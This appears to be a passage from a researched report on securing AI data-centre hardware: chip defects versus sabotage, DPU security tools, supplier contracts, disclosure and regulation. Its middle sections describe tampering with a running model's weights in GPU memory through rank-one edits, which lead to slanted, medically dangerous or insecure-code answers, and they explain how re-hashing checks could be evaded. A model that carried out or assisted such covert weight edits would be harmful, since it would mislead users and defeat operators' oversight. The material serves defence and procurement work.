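None of these tools checks whether the accelerator calculates correctly. When a model's results go wrong without an error message, the operator has to work out whether the cause is an attacker or silent data corruption from a defective chip.

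Hardware defects can look deliberate. In 2021, engineers at Facebook, now Meta, described a processor that handled most calculations correctly, but one of its cores gave the whole-number part of 1.1 to the 53rd power as 0 instead of 156. A program that used the result as a file size treated the file as empty and lost the data. When Meta later trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six to silent data corruption. That count excludes any corruption that went undetected.

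A few tests narrow down the cause:

| Test | Defective chip | Altered software or firmware on one server | Flaw or trojan in the chip's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same job on another accelerator of the same model | Correct | Correct | Still wrong |
| Reinstall everything from clean copies and run it again | Still wrong | Usually correct | Still wrong |
| Change the temperature or clock speed | The error often changes | The error usually stays | The error usually stays |
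| Run the job on a different model of chip | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The last column cannot distinguish an attack from an accidental error. In 1994, a design error made Intel's Pentium processor give wrong answers to certain divisions, and a trojan could cause the same errors. A trojan added to a single chip would look like an ordinary defect in every row.

Defects are much more common than sabotage, so operators should suspect them first. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 accelerators has ten defective ones and a 1% chance that an attacker has altered one. A wrong result is then about 1,000 times as likely to come from a defect, if both kinds of fault are equally easy to notice. An attacker could rely on the operator assuming a defect, so the operator should check more carefully for sabotage when errors keep affecting the same model or customer, or when they follow an unexplained software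 change. As with a failed delivery check, the operator should save the evidence before returning a faulty accelerator to the maker.

Argus can report a program or library that differs from the approved one, but it would probably have missed GPUBreach. That attack changed an instruction in the GPU's memory, which could have left the hash of the library on the host unchanged.

Repeating part of the work on a different accelerator catches errors whatever their cause. Repeating 1% of the steps adds about 1% to the computation. If a chip gets every step wrong, the operator has a 95% chance of noticing within about 300 steps. If it gets only one step in 1,000 wrong, reaching the same chance takes about 300,000 steps. The software has to add numbers in a fixed order, since rounding can otherwise make two working accelerators produce different results.

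### When the security tool is the danger

Argus must run with full privileges on the DPU to read all of the host's memory. An intruder who took over the DPU could use the same access to search for keys, or for a model's weights as the host loads them. Kerravala (2026) points out in *Nvidia built the AI factory* that vendors such as Palo Alto Networks and Check Point build on NVIDIA's platform, and that a flaw in software under nearly every AI workload becomes a risk for the whole industry. Two security vendors on the same DPU are less independent than they appear, because a single flaw in that platform could affect both.

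CrowdStrike's outage shows how much damage such a tool can do without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its Falcon agents a small file that described new attack techniques. The file made the agent look for a 21st piece of input when the software supplied only 20, so the agent read memory it should not have. Part of the agent ran in the Windows kernel, where such a mistake crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many by hand. The file did not affect Linux machines, which include most AI servers, but a month earlier Red Hat had warned that Falcon was triggering crashes on some Linux systems.

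The obvious remedy is to update a few machines first. An operator with 10,000 servers could start with 100, wait a day, then move to 1,000 and finally the rest. This would have contained the July 2024 failure, because the affected computers crashed almost at once. The files describing new threats went to every customer, including many who had chosen to stay one or two versions behind and believed this protected them. That choice applied only to the agent's program. CrowdStrike has since staged the threat files too and given customers control over them. Staging leaves the last servers without the newest detections for longer. It also does little against a malicious update that stays dormant at first, as the SolarWinds code did for up to two weeks.

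If a security tool runs on a DPU, a crash there does not directly crash the host's operating system. How much this helps depends on the tool's job. The server keeps running without a monitor if Argus fails, but it may lose its network or files if a firewall or Vault fails, and a training job that cannot save its progress will soon have to stop. The operator has to decide in advance whether traffic should continue unchecked when the tool fails. Continuing is usually sensible for a long training run on an isolated network, but stopping traffic is safer on servers shared by customers who do not trust each other.

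Limiting the vendor's rights is the most effective of the three replies. A console that only receives Argus data, as in Palo Alto Networks' XSIAM integration, cannot crash a server or read its memory. The arrangement is less safe if the console can also send commands back. CrowdStrike, for example, promotes automated responses to the threats it detects. An operator can let the console isolate one server automatically but require a person to approve anything larger.

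Most operators should therefore start by exporting selected Argus data, and should trial any tool that blocks traffic or files before adding it. The choice is harder for a frontier developer that expects state attackers, because the DPU's access to host memory would be valuable to them. The developer can run its models in confidential virtual machines, accept that the DPU can inspect little inside them, and use the DPU mainly to control which connections leave the server.

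## Finding and fixing flaws across companies

A security vendor needs the chipmaker to explain how an AI server works, and the chipmaker needs outsiders to find flaws its own engineers missed. Fixing a flaw can involve even more companies, as the MegaRAC patches showed. Many of these companies compete with each other, sell to each other, or both.

### Tampering with a model while it runs

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium, the firmware security company that found the MegaRAC flaw, published research on changing a model's answers through the equipment it runs on. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA, and the post carries both companies' names.

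The attacker in this research already controls a privileged part of the server. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that this part could be software, firmware, a memory controller, a management processor or a connected device, and that the host machine is the easiest target. The headline *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) could therefore mislead, because an attacker who takes over the host's operating system does not need a flaw in the accelerator's silicon.

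*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the researchers changed the weights of running models. In one scenario, this made a model give a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In another, the altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. It briefed the NSA and CISA, and two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings.

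Geller adds a less dramatic example from Eclypsium, in which a small change makes a code-writing model choose an unsafe component or weaken a certificate check. This could do a company more lasting harm, because the bad code stays in its products after someone restores the model.

An attacker can make such a change very narrow. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, demonstrate a related attack for Stealthium, a company that sells GPU monitoring. A malicious Python module rewrites weights in GPU memory using rank-one model editing (ROME), a method that researchers developed to change single facts in a model. If *W* is the table of weights in one layer and *x* is the layer's input, the layer normally calculates *Wx*. After the edit it calculates

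new output = *Wx* + *u*(*v* · *x*)

where *v* represents the chosen subject and *u* is the change the attacker wants. The term *v* · *x* measures how strongly the input matches the subject. For unrelated inputs it is close to zero, so the model answers as before. Rowhammer attackers, by contrast, can change only the bits that happen to be weak.

### Which defences would notice

Verification normally happens before the model starts running. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium, which calls the result an "integrity gap" between the checked files and the model that is producing answers. The gap also covers the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which is held in memory too.

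Eclypsium says the tampering stays out of sight of traditional security controls. The ratings below are not results from its demonstration. They follow from how each defence works:

| Defence | Effect on an attacker who changes weights in memory |
|---|---|
| Checking the signature on the model files | None, because the stored files do not change |
| Attestation before loading | Can catch altered start-up firmware, but not an intruder who arrives later |
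| Monitoring from a DPU | May spot the intruder's program on the host, but does not examine the accelerator's memory |
| Confidential mode | Should block an intruder on the host, but not one inside the customer's virtual machine |
| Asking the model fixed test questions | Catches crude damage, but easily misses a narrow edit |
| Hashing the weights again in the accelerator's memory | Catches any change still present, unless the attacker can falsify the check |

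If an edit affects one question in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random questions has less than a 10% chance of including an affected one. Repeatedly hashing the weights is much better at finding narrow edits. But an attacker could restore the original weights before the next check, and someone who controls the driver could report a false hash. Stojaczyk and Tinoco say their company's sensor traces each program on the GPU to the Python code that launched it, but they describe detecting changes to the weights as ongoing research.

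An NVIDIA spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this route, 何 reports. This answer is fair for customers who use confidential mode and keep intruders out of their virtual machines, but customers who rent an ordinary container don't have this protection.

The demonstration ran on NVIDIA's platform, though Eclypsium says the problem also applies to other companies' hardware. Both companies have something to gain from the research. Eclypsium sells a product that checks NVIDIA GPUs, AI servers and BMCs, and in December 2025 it announced that it had joined Inception, NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA was promoting a new security platform when the research came out.

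The result is believable despite these interests. Someone who can write to a model's memory should be able to change its answers, and two outside experts agreed with the findings. The demonstration is much weaker evidence of how often attackers will gain that access. For most operators, the sensible response is to do more of what they should already be doing: isolating BMCs, updating drivers and limiting who has administrator rights on the host.

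### GPUThor's disclosure, date by date

Eclypsium and NVIDIA worked together from the start. More often, outsiders find a flaw on their own and have to decide whom to tell and when. In coordinated disclosure, they tell the maker privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, gives makers 90 days by default.

The University of Toronto team behind GPUThor, the Rowhammer attack that got past error-correcting memory (ECC), gave NVIDIA longer to respond. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the team also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and kept the work secret until NVIDIA had updated its guidance.

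| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report to NVIDIA | Who could use the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | The team reports the attack to NVIDIA | 0 | NVIDIA and the three cloud companies, once told |
| 21 August | NVIDIA publishes a security notice | 114 | Any operator that reads it |
| 25 August | The team publishes its paper | 118 | Operators and skilled attackers |
| 15 November | Planned release of the code | 200 | Anyone with an affected card |

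For the first 114 days, the large cloud companies could protect their customers, but smaller companies that rented out the affected workstation cards probably did not know they needed to. Operators that already had both ECC and the IOMMU on were fairly well protected throughout. Operators that had only followed NVIDIA's 2025 advice to turn on ECC would have wrongly thought they were safe.

The case for such a long embargo is weaker here than for most flaws. An embargo usually gives engineers time to write and test a patch, but The Next Web reports that no patch exists and that the researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware. The main remedies in the August notice were settings that many owners could have changed in April. NVIDIA could have advised using the IOMMU alongside ECC without explaining why. Attackers might have guessed that ECC had failed, but they would still have had to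 work out the technique, and the team had to uncover two undocumented behaviours of the memory system to do that.

The 82 days between the paper and the planned code release were more useful because operators had time to change settings and move customers while attackers had to rebuild the method from the paper. Releasing the code helps attackers, but it also lets operators test their own cards.

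### When the hardware cannot be patched

According to CyberInsider, the researchers recommend ECC that can handle several changed bits, along with two newer memory defences. Refresh Management gives the memory chip extra time to refresh heavily used rows. Per-Row Activation Counting counts the activations of every row, so the chip can identify the rows an attacker is using without guesswork. Both have to be built into the memory, so owners of existing cards can't add them.

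A warranty replacement doesn't help, because a new card of the same model has the same weakness. An owner can stop sharing the affected cards and keep them for its own work, which is cheaper than scrapping them. But The Next Web warns that even an unshared card is at risk if it runs untrusted code, such as a package that a training script downloads or an AI agent in a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs).

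NVIDIA had a simpler task with a software flaw that same August, because it could fix the flaw with an update. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents, to reach the program that served the model and persistently change the model's behaviour. They used DNS rebinding, which makes a victim's browser send commands to a program outsiders shouldn't be able to reach. The effect resembled Eclypsium's.

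### What the industry's shared bodies have produced

Private reports between two companies don't help much with flaws in code that everyone uses. Several groups aim to bring companies together to deal with these flaws, but their memberships overlap so much that comparing them is little help in judging which group is useful.

Project Glasswing has the strongest record of finding and repairing flaws. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source maintainers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One public example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which maintainers had fixed by the time of the announcement. Outsiders can examine that fix, which makes it better evidence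 than a count of flaws. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing what its models can do. Companies outside the project also had to wait for others to release patches.

The Coalition for Secure AI, which began in July 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS Open, mostly writes guidance. Its publications cover signing model files and responding to security incidents in AI systems. An operator can use the incident guidance to decide in advance who will isolate a server and who will preserve the evidence if a model starts giving strange answers. This work is useful, but it doesn't involve finding or repairing flaws in particular products.

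*Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than 40 technology companies launched the alliance, the newest of the three, on 26 July 2026 to develop open-source tools for defence with AI. The alliance also opposes calls to restrict access to open models, and *Nvidia pushes ahead with security alliance for AI openness* (Saran, 2026) describes promoting openness as part of its purpose. NVIDIA benefits commercially if more people run open models on its chips. The launch showed that the members agree on a policy, but whether maintainers fix real flaws with the alliance's tools will be a better test of its security work.

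None of the three is mainly about hardware. An operator will usually learn more about a particular BMC or network card from an OCP SAFE report on its firmware.

### What AI systems have found, and who repairs it

Some of the flaws Mythos Preview found matter directly to AI data centres. Anthropic said the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, without human guidance, to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. Most AI servers run Linux, and Eclypsium's attacker starts with this kind of access to the host. Maintainers had patched the flaws before Anthropic announced them.

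The model also found a flaw in a hypervisor that let a virtual machine write to the host's memory where it shouldn't. This threatens the separation between customers, although the model could not turn it into a working takeover. The model worked on programs without their source code too, and Anthropic said the model had found firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones. BMC and accelerator firmware is also closed-source, so similar methods should work there, though a phone is easier to obtain and test than an AI server.

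The evidence for chip designs is thinner, since Hasan and colleagues tried their AI workflow on only one module.

When Glasswing began, Anthropic said that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. That figure makes the maintainers look slower than they were, because many of the findings were recent and people had to confirm each one before reporting it. Even so, a model can search many programs at once, while a small team may have to review every fix.

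A firmware team that receives 60 valid reports a month and can fix 20 falls behind by 40 a month. If only three of the 60 are serious and the team identifies them correctly, it can still fix those three promptly. Sorting reports well may therefore matter more than finding more flaws. AI can also help write the fixes, but someone still has to test the firmware on every affected board, and operators have to schedule downtime.

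Whenever a company publishes a firmware fix, attackers can compare the new version with the old, see what changed and attack machines that haven't been updated. AI makes this comparison faster. The danger is greatest when several brands share the same code, because the first brand to publish its update can reveal the flaw in all the others.

Operators can shorten their exposure to a flaw without waiting for a supplier's patch. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reports that hundreds of GPU servers reachable from outside were open to a flaw in DCGM Exporter, NVIDIA's tool for publishing GPU measurements. The flaw let attackers crash the monitoring without logging in. An operator that loses those measurements could miss the rise in memory errors that reveals a Rowhammer attack. Blocking outside access to the tool keeps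 outsiders from reaching the flaw, even if it is unpatched.

### Why companies hold back

Secrecy agreements protect customers while engineers prepare a fix, but they also give a head start to those who are told early. The Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws became public in January 2018, about seven months after researchers reported them to Intel. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some large customers, including China's Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Several smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws when the public did.

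Choosing whom to tell about a flaw has become harder since September 2021, when China began requiring companies that make network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days. Huawei uses MegaRAC, so a researcher who warns every affected brand may also be warning the Chinese government. Leaving Huawei out, however, would expose its customers for longer. A short embargo limits the harm from either choice.

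Lawyers worry that rivals who meet to discuss suppliers could break competition law. Exchanging technical details of a flaw carries little risk of this, but agreeing to stop buying from a supplier could be illegal. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave American companies some protection from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over the information they shared. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November, but only until the end of January 2026. Companies building a permanent reporting system need more certainty.

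Liability can discourage a company from looking for flaws, because once it knows about one, a customer who suffers an attack can ask why the company did nothing. Outside researchers may fear being sued, since licence terms often forbid reverse-engineering firmware. A manufacturer can remove much of that fear by publicly promising not to sue people who test in good faith and report privately.

When firmware is closed, even a large company may be unable to fix its own product. NVIDIA says its DGX H100 servers rely on baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which often run other companies' firmware, and that it rigorously evaluates outside suppliers' components. NVIDIA's security team could find flaws in AMI's BMC firmware, but AMI had to fix them. Closed firmware also offers less protection than it used to, because AI models can now look for flaws in compiled programs.

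Vendors' reluctance to criticise their partners is the hardest obstacle to judge from outside. A security vendor that depends on NVIDIA for technical help or a place in a recommended design has a reason to choose findings that NVIDIA will accept. Eclypsium's research with NVIDIA concluded that customers should pay more attention to infrastructure, a message that suited both companies. GPUThor, by a university team, instead showed that NVIDIA's existing advice was inadequate. Operators should give more weight to a partner's finding when it leads the chipmaker to change a product, or when someone without a commercial tie has repeated the work.

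## Writing requirements into contracts and judging whether they are met

A supplier that learns of a flaw in its product can usually keep quiet about it unless a law or contract requires disclosure. An operator can ask for signed firmware or prompt repairs, but can insist only on what the supplier has agreed to provide. The operator has the most influence before agreeing to the contract, because afterwards the supplier can refuse extra requests or charge for them.

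Much of the source material for such contracts is in SP 800-161, NIST's general guide to supply chain risk, published in 2022 and last updated in November 2024. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues tells organisations to follow that guide in most dealings with suppliers and adds requirements specific to accelerators.

### Keeping track of suppliers

SP 800-161 asks for an inventory of tier one suppliers, the companies an organisation buys from directly. Each entry records the contract, what the company supplies, which systems use it and how critical those systems are. A rental company's inventory might begin like this:

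| Contract | Product | Used in | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-014 | GPU servers and their firmware updates | All customer clusters | High |
| 2026-022 | Cooling units with remote management | Building 1 | High |
| 2026-031 | Steel racks | Building 1 | Low |

AMI would not appear in this inventory, because operators get its BMC firmware through a server maker. The SL5 draft therefore also calls for checks on suppliers' suppliers, several steps up the chain. An easy first step is to add a column naming the company that writes each product's firmware. When another flaw like the one in MegaRAC becomes public, the operator can search that column instead of writing to every server maker.

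The draft calls for continuous assessment of every supplier's security, integrity, resilience, quality, trustworthiness and authenticity. The NIST control behind it also covers foreign ownership and how well a supplier checks its own suppliers. Few operators can do all this for hundreds of companies. A workable compromise is to review critical suppliers every year and after any breach, change of owner or factory, or missed repair deadline. Operators can review the other suppliers when their contracts come up for renewal.

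Questionnaires are weak evidence because suppliers assess themselves. The time a supplier takes to deliver security fixes is better evidence, and anyone can calculate it from public advisories. Lenovo, for example, took about four times as long as HPE to pass on AMI's fix for MegaRAC.

### What to put in the contract

NIST's control on purchasing lists nine things a contract should contain. Four of them turn a vague promise into something a buyer can check. For encrypted links between accelerators, they might read:

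- **Function:** the accelerator encrypts all data it sends to other accelerators.
- **Strength:** the encryption withstands an attacker who records the traffic and controls the host.
- **Assurance:** the maker supplies its test results and an independent review of the design.
- **Acceptance:** the buyer may refuse the delivery if it finds readable data on a link.

The other five cover the controls needed, the documentation, how that documentation is protected, the settings where the product is developed and used, and who is responsible for what. For accelerators, the SL5 draft calls for contracts to name the hardware security features and let the buyer test them before acceptance.

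The supplier's duties should continue after delivery. NIST's control on testing requires developers to keep assessing their products, produce evidence of the results and correct flaws through a process the buyer can verify, but the operator has to add the deadlines.

Server makers depend on other companies to meet those deadlines, so the draft would have the main supplier pass its security duties on to its subcontractors. Copying the clause word for word can leave the server maker too little time. Suppose it promises a fix within 30 days of anyone in the chain learning about a serious flaw, and needs 14 days to build and test an update. Its firmware supplier then has 16 days. If the server maker gives that supplier 30 days as well, the fix can be two weeks late even though the supplier delivers on time.

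When a supplier passes its duties on to a subcontractor, the operator normally still cannot make a claim against the subcontractor, because the two have no contract. The operator should therefore obtain a right to see the subcontractor's evidence, or to have an auditor see it.

A contract can also cover early warnings about security flaws. Smaller rental companies probably heard about GPUThor months after NVIDIA did. A large buyer could require its chipmaker to warn it as early as any other customer. A small buyer is unlikely to get that term, but it could ask for early advice on safe settings, without the details of the flaw.

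The contract also has to set out what happens if a supplier fails to meet the requirements. Suppliers often limit their liability to roughly the price of the order, which may be a small fraction of what a stolen model cost to train. The right to withhold payment, refuse a delivery or have faulty equipment replaced therefore protects the buyer better than compensation after a theft.

### Using several suppliers, or only one

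The draft asks for diverse suppliers where feasible. Splitting an order between suppliers helps with shortages but not with tampering. An operator can make tampering harder by sending data through two companies' products, one after the other. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, following what the NSA calls the "Rule of Two".

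If each of the two devices has a 2% chance of being compromised, and the chances are independent, the chance that an attacker can read the traffic is 0.04%. Using two devices also makes the link less reliable. If each device is out of order 1% of the time and blocks traffic when it fails, the link is down almost 2% of the time. The draft lists backup arrangements for such devices as an open question.

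This approach doesn't work for accelerators, because an accelerator has to hold the model's weights while it computes. Buyers also have few accelerators to choose from. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, notes that the small number of AI hardware vendors weakens buyers' bargaining position. Where the market offers no alternative, the SL5 draft calls for other measures to reduce the risk, but leaves the organisation to choose them.

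An operator can ask for the right to maintain a product's firmware if the supplier closes or ends support. The draft recommends keeping the source code, build scripts and tests for critical components. An independent agent can hold these and release them only when needed. These materials are of little use if the device accepts only firmware signed with the supplier's key, so the contract also has to provide a secure way to replace that key.

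Nobody can take over a modern accelerator in this way. An operator that can buy from only one chipmaker can keep spare units, run its own verifier and tighten the defences it controls, such as network isolation. It can also join other buyers in asking for the same features, since a chipmaker is more likely to build a feature for several large customers than for one. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group behind the SL5 draft includes AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers.

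### Testing one clause: "firmware is verified at start-up"

Suppose a contract says only that "the server shall verify its firmware at start-up". A supplier could comply in any of these ways:

| What the supplier delivers | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a hash stored beside the firmware | Change both |
| A signature check that logs a failure but starts the firmware anyway | Run altered firmware |
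| A check of the host's UEFI only | Alter the BMC, network cards or accelerators |
| A check that accepts every version the maker ever signed | Reinstall a version with a known flaw |
| A check that administrators can turn off | Turn it off after breaking into the host |
| A check that trusts a key meant for testing | Sign malicious firmware, if the key has leaked |

The last case has happened. In 2024 Binarly reported that hundreds of device models from several manufacturers relied for Secure Boot on an AMI test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and that the private half of the key had leaked. The machines verified their start-up software, but anyone with the leaked key could get past the check.

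A better clause would contain these terms:

1. The duty covers every component in an attached list, including the BMC, UEFI, accelerators, network cards and root-of-trust chips.
2. Starting from code that nobody can change after manufacture, each stage checks the maker's signature on the next before running it.
3. The component refuses firmware that is altered, unsigned, signed with an unlisted key or older than an agreed version, and starts from a protected backup instead.
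4. The check is on at delivery, and nobody can turn it off from the host or the BMC.
5. The component signs a record of what it started, for comparison with reference values.

Before delivery, the supplier must provide evidence for each term: the list of components, the public keys each component accepts, the reference values, and an independent review that identifies the firmware by hash. If a component can't check signatures, as is the case with some reconfigurable chips, the supplier should list it as an exception so the operator can decide whether to accept it.

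The operator then tests a spare server. Offering a device altered firmware as an update, as in the acceptance tests for accelerators, does not settle the matter. A device could reject the bad update and still run whatever it finds in its flash memory at start-up. The tester therefore has to bypass the update process:

| Test | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Write an altered image directly into the flash memory and switch on | The component refuses it and starts the backup |
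| Do the same with a genuine but outdated version | The same |
| Do the same with an image the maker has signed with its test key | The same |
| Try to turn the check off with full administrator rights | The check stays on |
| Start the server normally and read the signed record | It matches the reference values |

Operators may be unable to reach memory sealed inside an accelerator's package. They can instead ask an independent reviewer to watch the maker run the test on that memory.

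A server may also run for months after it starts. The SL5 draft adds continuous checking of attestations, with logs that reveal tampering. Genuine firmware can still have flaws, as AMI's did, so the contract needs both the start-up clause and the repair deadline.

### Who owes what

| Party | Main duties | Evidence it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Builds in the root of trust and memory isolation, signs and repairs firmware | Design reviews, reference values, security advisories |
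| Server maker | Secures the BMC and UEFI, passes on fixes, ships with protections on | Platform certificates, bills of materials, dates of past updates |
| Operator | Checks deliveries, installs updates, separates customers | Acceptance results, attestation records, clean-up records |
| Customer | Protects its keys and virtual machines, allows time for maintenance | Its verification policy, a list of who can approve changes |
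| Security vendor | Detects attacks with as few privileges as possible, stages its updates | Trial results, a list of its access rights, update records |

Contractual duties often go unmet where two parties depend on each other. A server maker may publish a fix for a security flaw on time, but the operator cannot install it if its contract with a customer forbids interrupting a training run. The operator should agree on emergency downtime with the customer before such a flaw appears.

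*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says that NIST's draft SP 800-239 treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, users and model owners but emphasizes operators most. This is understandable because the operator deals with every other party in the table.

### What the current texts cover

Several of these texts are overlays, which adjust an existing catalogue of security controls, usually NIST's SP 800-53, for a particular use.

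| Text | What it covers | What it leaves out | Binding by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-161 | Supply chain risk in any organisation | Features specific to accelerators | Not on private companies |
| NIST SP 800-234 (2026) | An overlay for scientific supercomputers | What is different about AI data centres | Not on private companies |
| NIST SP 800-239, draft of July 2026 | Threats to an AI data centre's computing environment, with basic advice | Supply chain, personnel, buildings, power and cooling | No |
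| SL5 draft, version 0.1 | Measures against leading states that take years to prepare | Most ordinary controls, and defences specific to misaligned AI | No |
| RAND's SL3 measures (2024) | Protecting weights from criminals, industrial spies and insiders | Sabotage and outages | No |

An operator cannot simply attach one of these to a contract. Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data centres lack established security standards of their own, and describe their draft as groundwork for later guidelines. They plan to build on the supercomputer overlay. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models, and found that the standards were not designed for that purpose. For instance, the fast links between accelerators lack the points where a firewall can inspect traffic on an ordinary network. The Foundation also recommends overlays,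 starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems.

Voluntary texts become binding when a buyer writes them into a contract. Wiley Rein notes that US government contractors already have to follow SP 800-53 under federal purchasing rules, and SP 800-161 in specific procurements. A private operator can do the same, but it has to specify the details these texts leave open. NIST's control on assessing suppliers lets each organisation define the frequency, and the SL5 draft doesn't set one either. A contract that states only "the supplier shall follow SP 800-161" may let the supplier decide that one assessment every five years is enough.

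The SL5 draft also leaves open who should judge compliance. For building security, it lets a company's own security chief certify the site, but lists as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance.

### The US defence act

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers insiders, tampering, theft, monitoring and supply chains. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that for national security systems. The secretary must then amend the department's purchasing rules, or take similar action, to make the framework binding on companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

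The section is unclear about hardware. It names counterfeit parts as a supply chain risk and covers "all associated components" of an AI system, but its examples of components are code, weights, methods, data and evaluation software. A chipmaker that sells only to a cloud company is probably not covered directly, though the cloud company could pass duties on to it.

*CMMC for AI* (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, 2026) notes that section 1513 sets a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress report to Congress, but none for the framework itself. The section imposes duties only on the department, not on suppliers, until the department changes its purchasing rules.

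The framework is also supposed to extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defence contractors protect government information. Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, reports that many contractors would have needed independent assessments from 10 November 2026. The department, now called the Department of War, suspended that phase on 13 July. Contractors still have to assess themselves and affirm each year that they comply. At the higher level, they assess themselves against 110 requirements every three years. The government also assesses selected companies itself. The task force reviewing the scheme outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

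### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, applies to hardware and software sold in the European Union, wherever the manufacturer is based. The regulation as adopted sets these dates:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The regulation enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
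| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including security by design |

In December 2026, manufacturers therefore have a binding duty to report, but do not yet have to meet the regulation's design requirements. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also tell affected users. The duty covers products sold before it took effect. GPUThor would probably not have triggered it, because the attack has no publicly known victims. Operators still need their own contract clause to get early warning of such attacks.

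The authority that receives a report may, for security reasons, delay sharing it with its counterparts in other countries. The conditions for such delays date from December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881 supplementing Cyber Resilience Act*.

From December 2027, manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. They will also have to keep a software bill of materials and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many manufacturers can assess their own products, but hypervisors, firewalls and tamper-resistant processors generally need an outside assessment.

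The regulation has gaps that matter for AI. It excludes products made only for defence or national security. It also covers only products that companies put on the market, so it probably does not cover a chip that a cloud company designs and uses only in its own data centres.

### Mandatory rules or voluntary standards

IAPS makes the main economic argument for mandatory rules, which is that private firms underinvest in security because they do not pay the full cost of a breach. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $200 million and everyone else $800 million. A $20 million defence that lowers the chance of the theft by five percentage points would save the developer only $10 million on average, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it, even though it would save $50 million on average when everyone's losses are counted.

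Rules also help buyers who cannot negotiate. A small rental company could not get a chipmaker to promise five years of updates, but the Cyber Resilience Act will require roughly that. IAPS adds that a recognised standard would be useful even if it stayed voluntary, because companies with good security could prove it to customers, investors and insurers.

CMMC shows what can go wrong. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as saying "Compliance doesn't equal security". Davies said the scheme hit small and medium-sized companies "inappropriately hard", checked them only at single points in time and did not cover the protection of production lines. The last complaint is especially relevant to chipmaking, because the virus at TSMC stopped factories without stealing government data. More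 than half of the respondents to the department's consultation favoured the pause, but they included many companies that would have had to pay for the assessments.

The assessors asked how the government would now prove that contractors follow the rules. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argues that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. Self-assessment discourages some lying, since a contractor that knowingly lies to the government risks a fraud case. It does much less about honest mistakes, because a company that believes its firmware check works has little reason to look for a forgotten test key.

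Section 1513 directs the secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Technical rules can also go out of date quickly. A 2025 rule requiring error-correcting memory to protect against Rowhammer would have looked sensible until GPUThor bypassed that protection a year later.

The case for mandatory rules is strongest for a few protections that are cheap, well understood and easy to test: signed firmware, no shared default passwords, prompt reporting of exploited flaws and updates for a guaranteed period. The case is much weaker for the SL5 draft's unproven requirements, such as preventing composition attacks. Governments can pursue those through research funding and their own purchases, and make them compulsory once buyers can test whether a chip complies.
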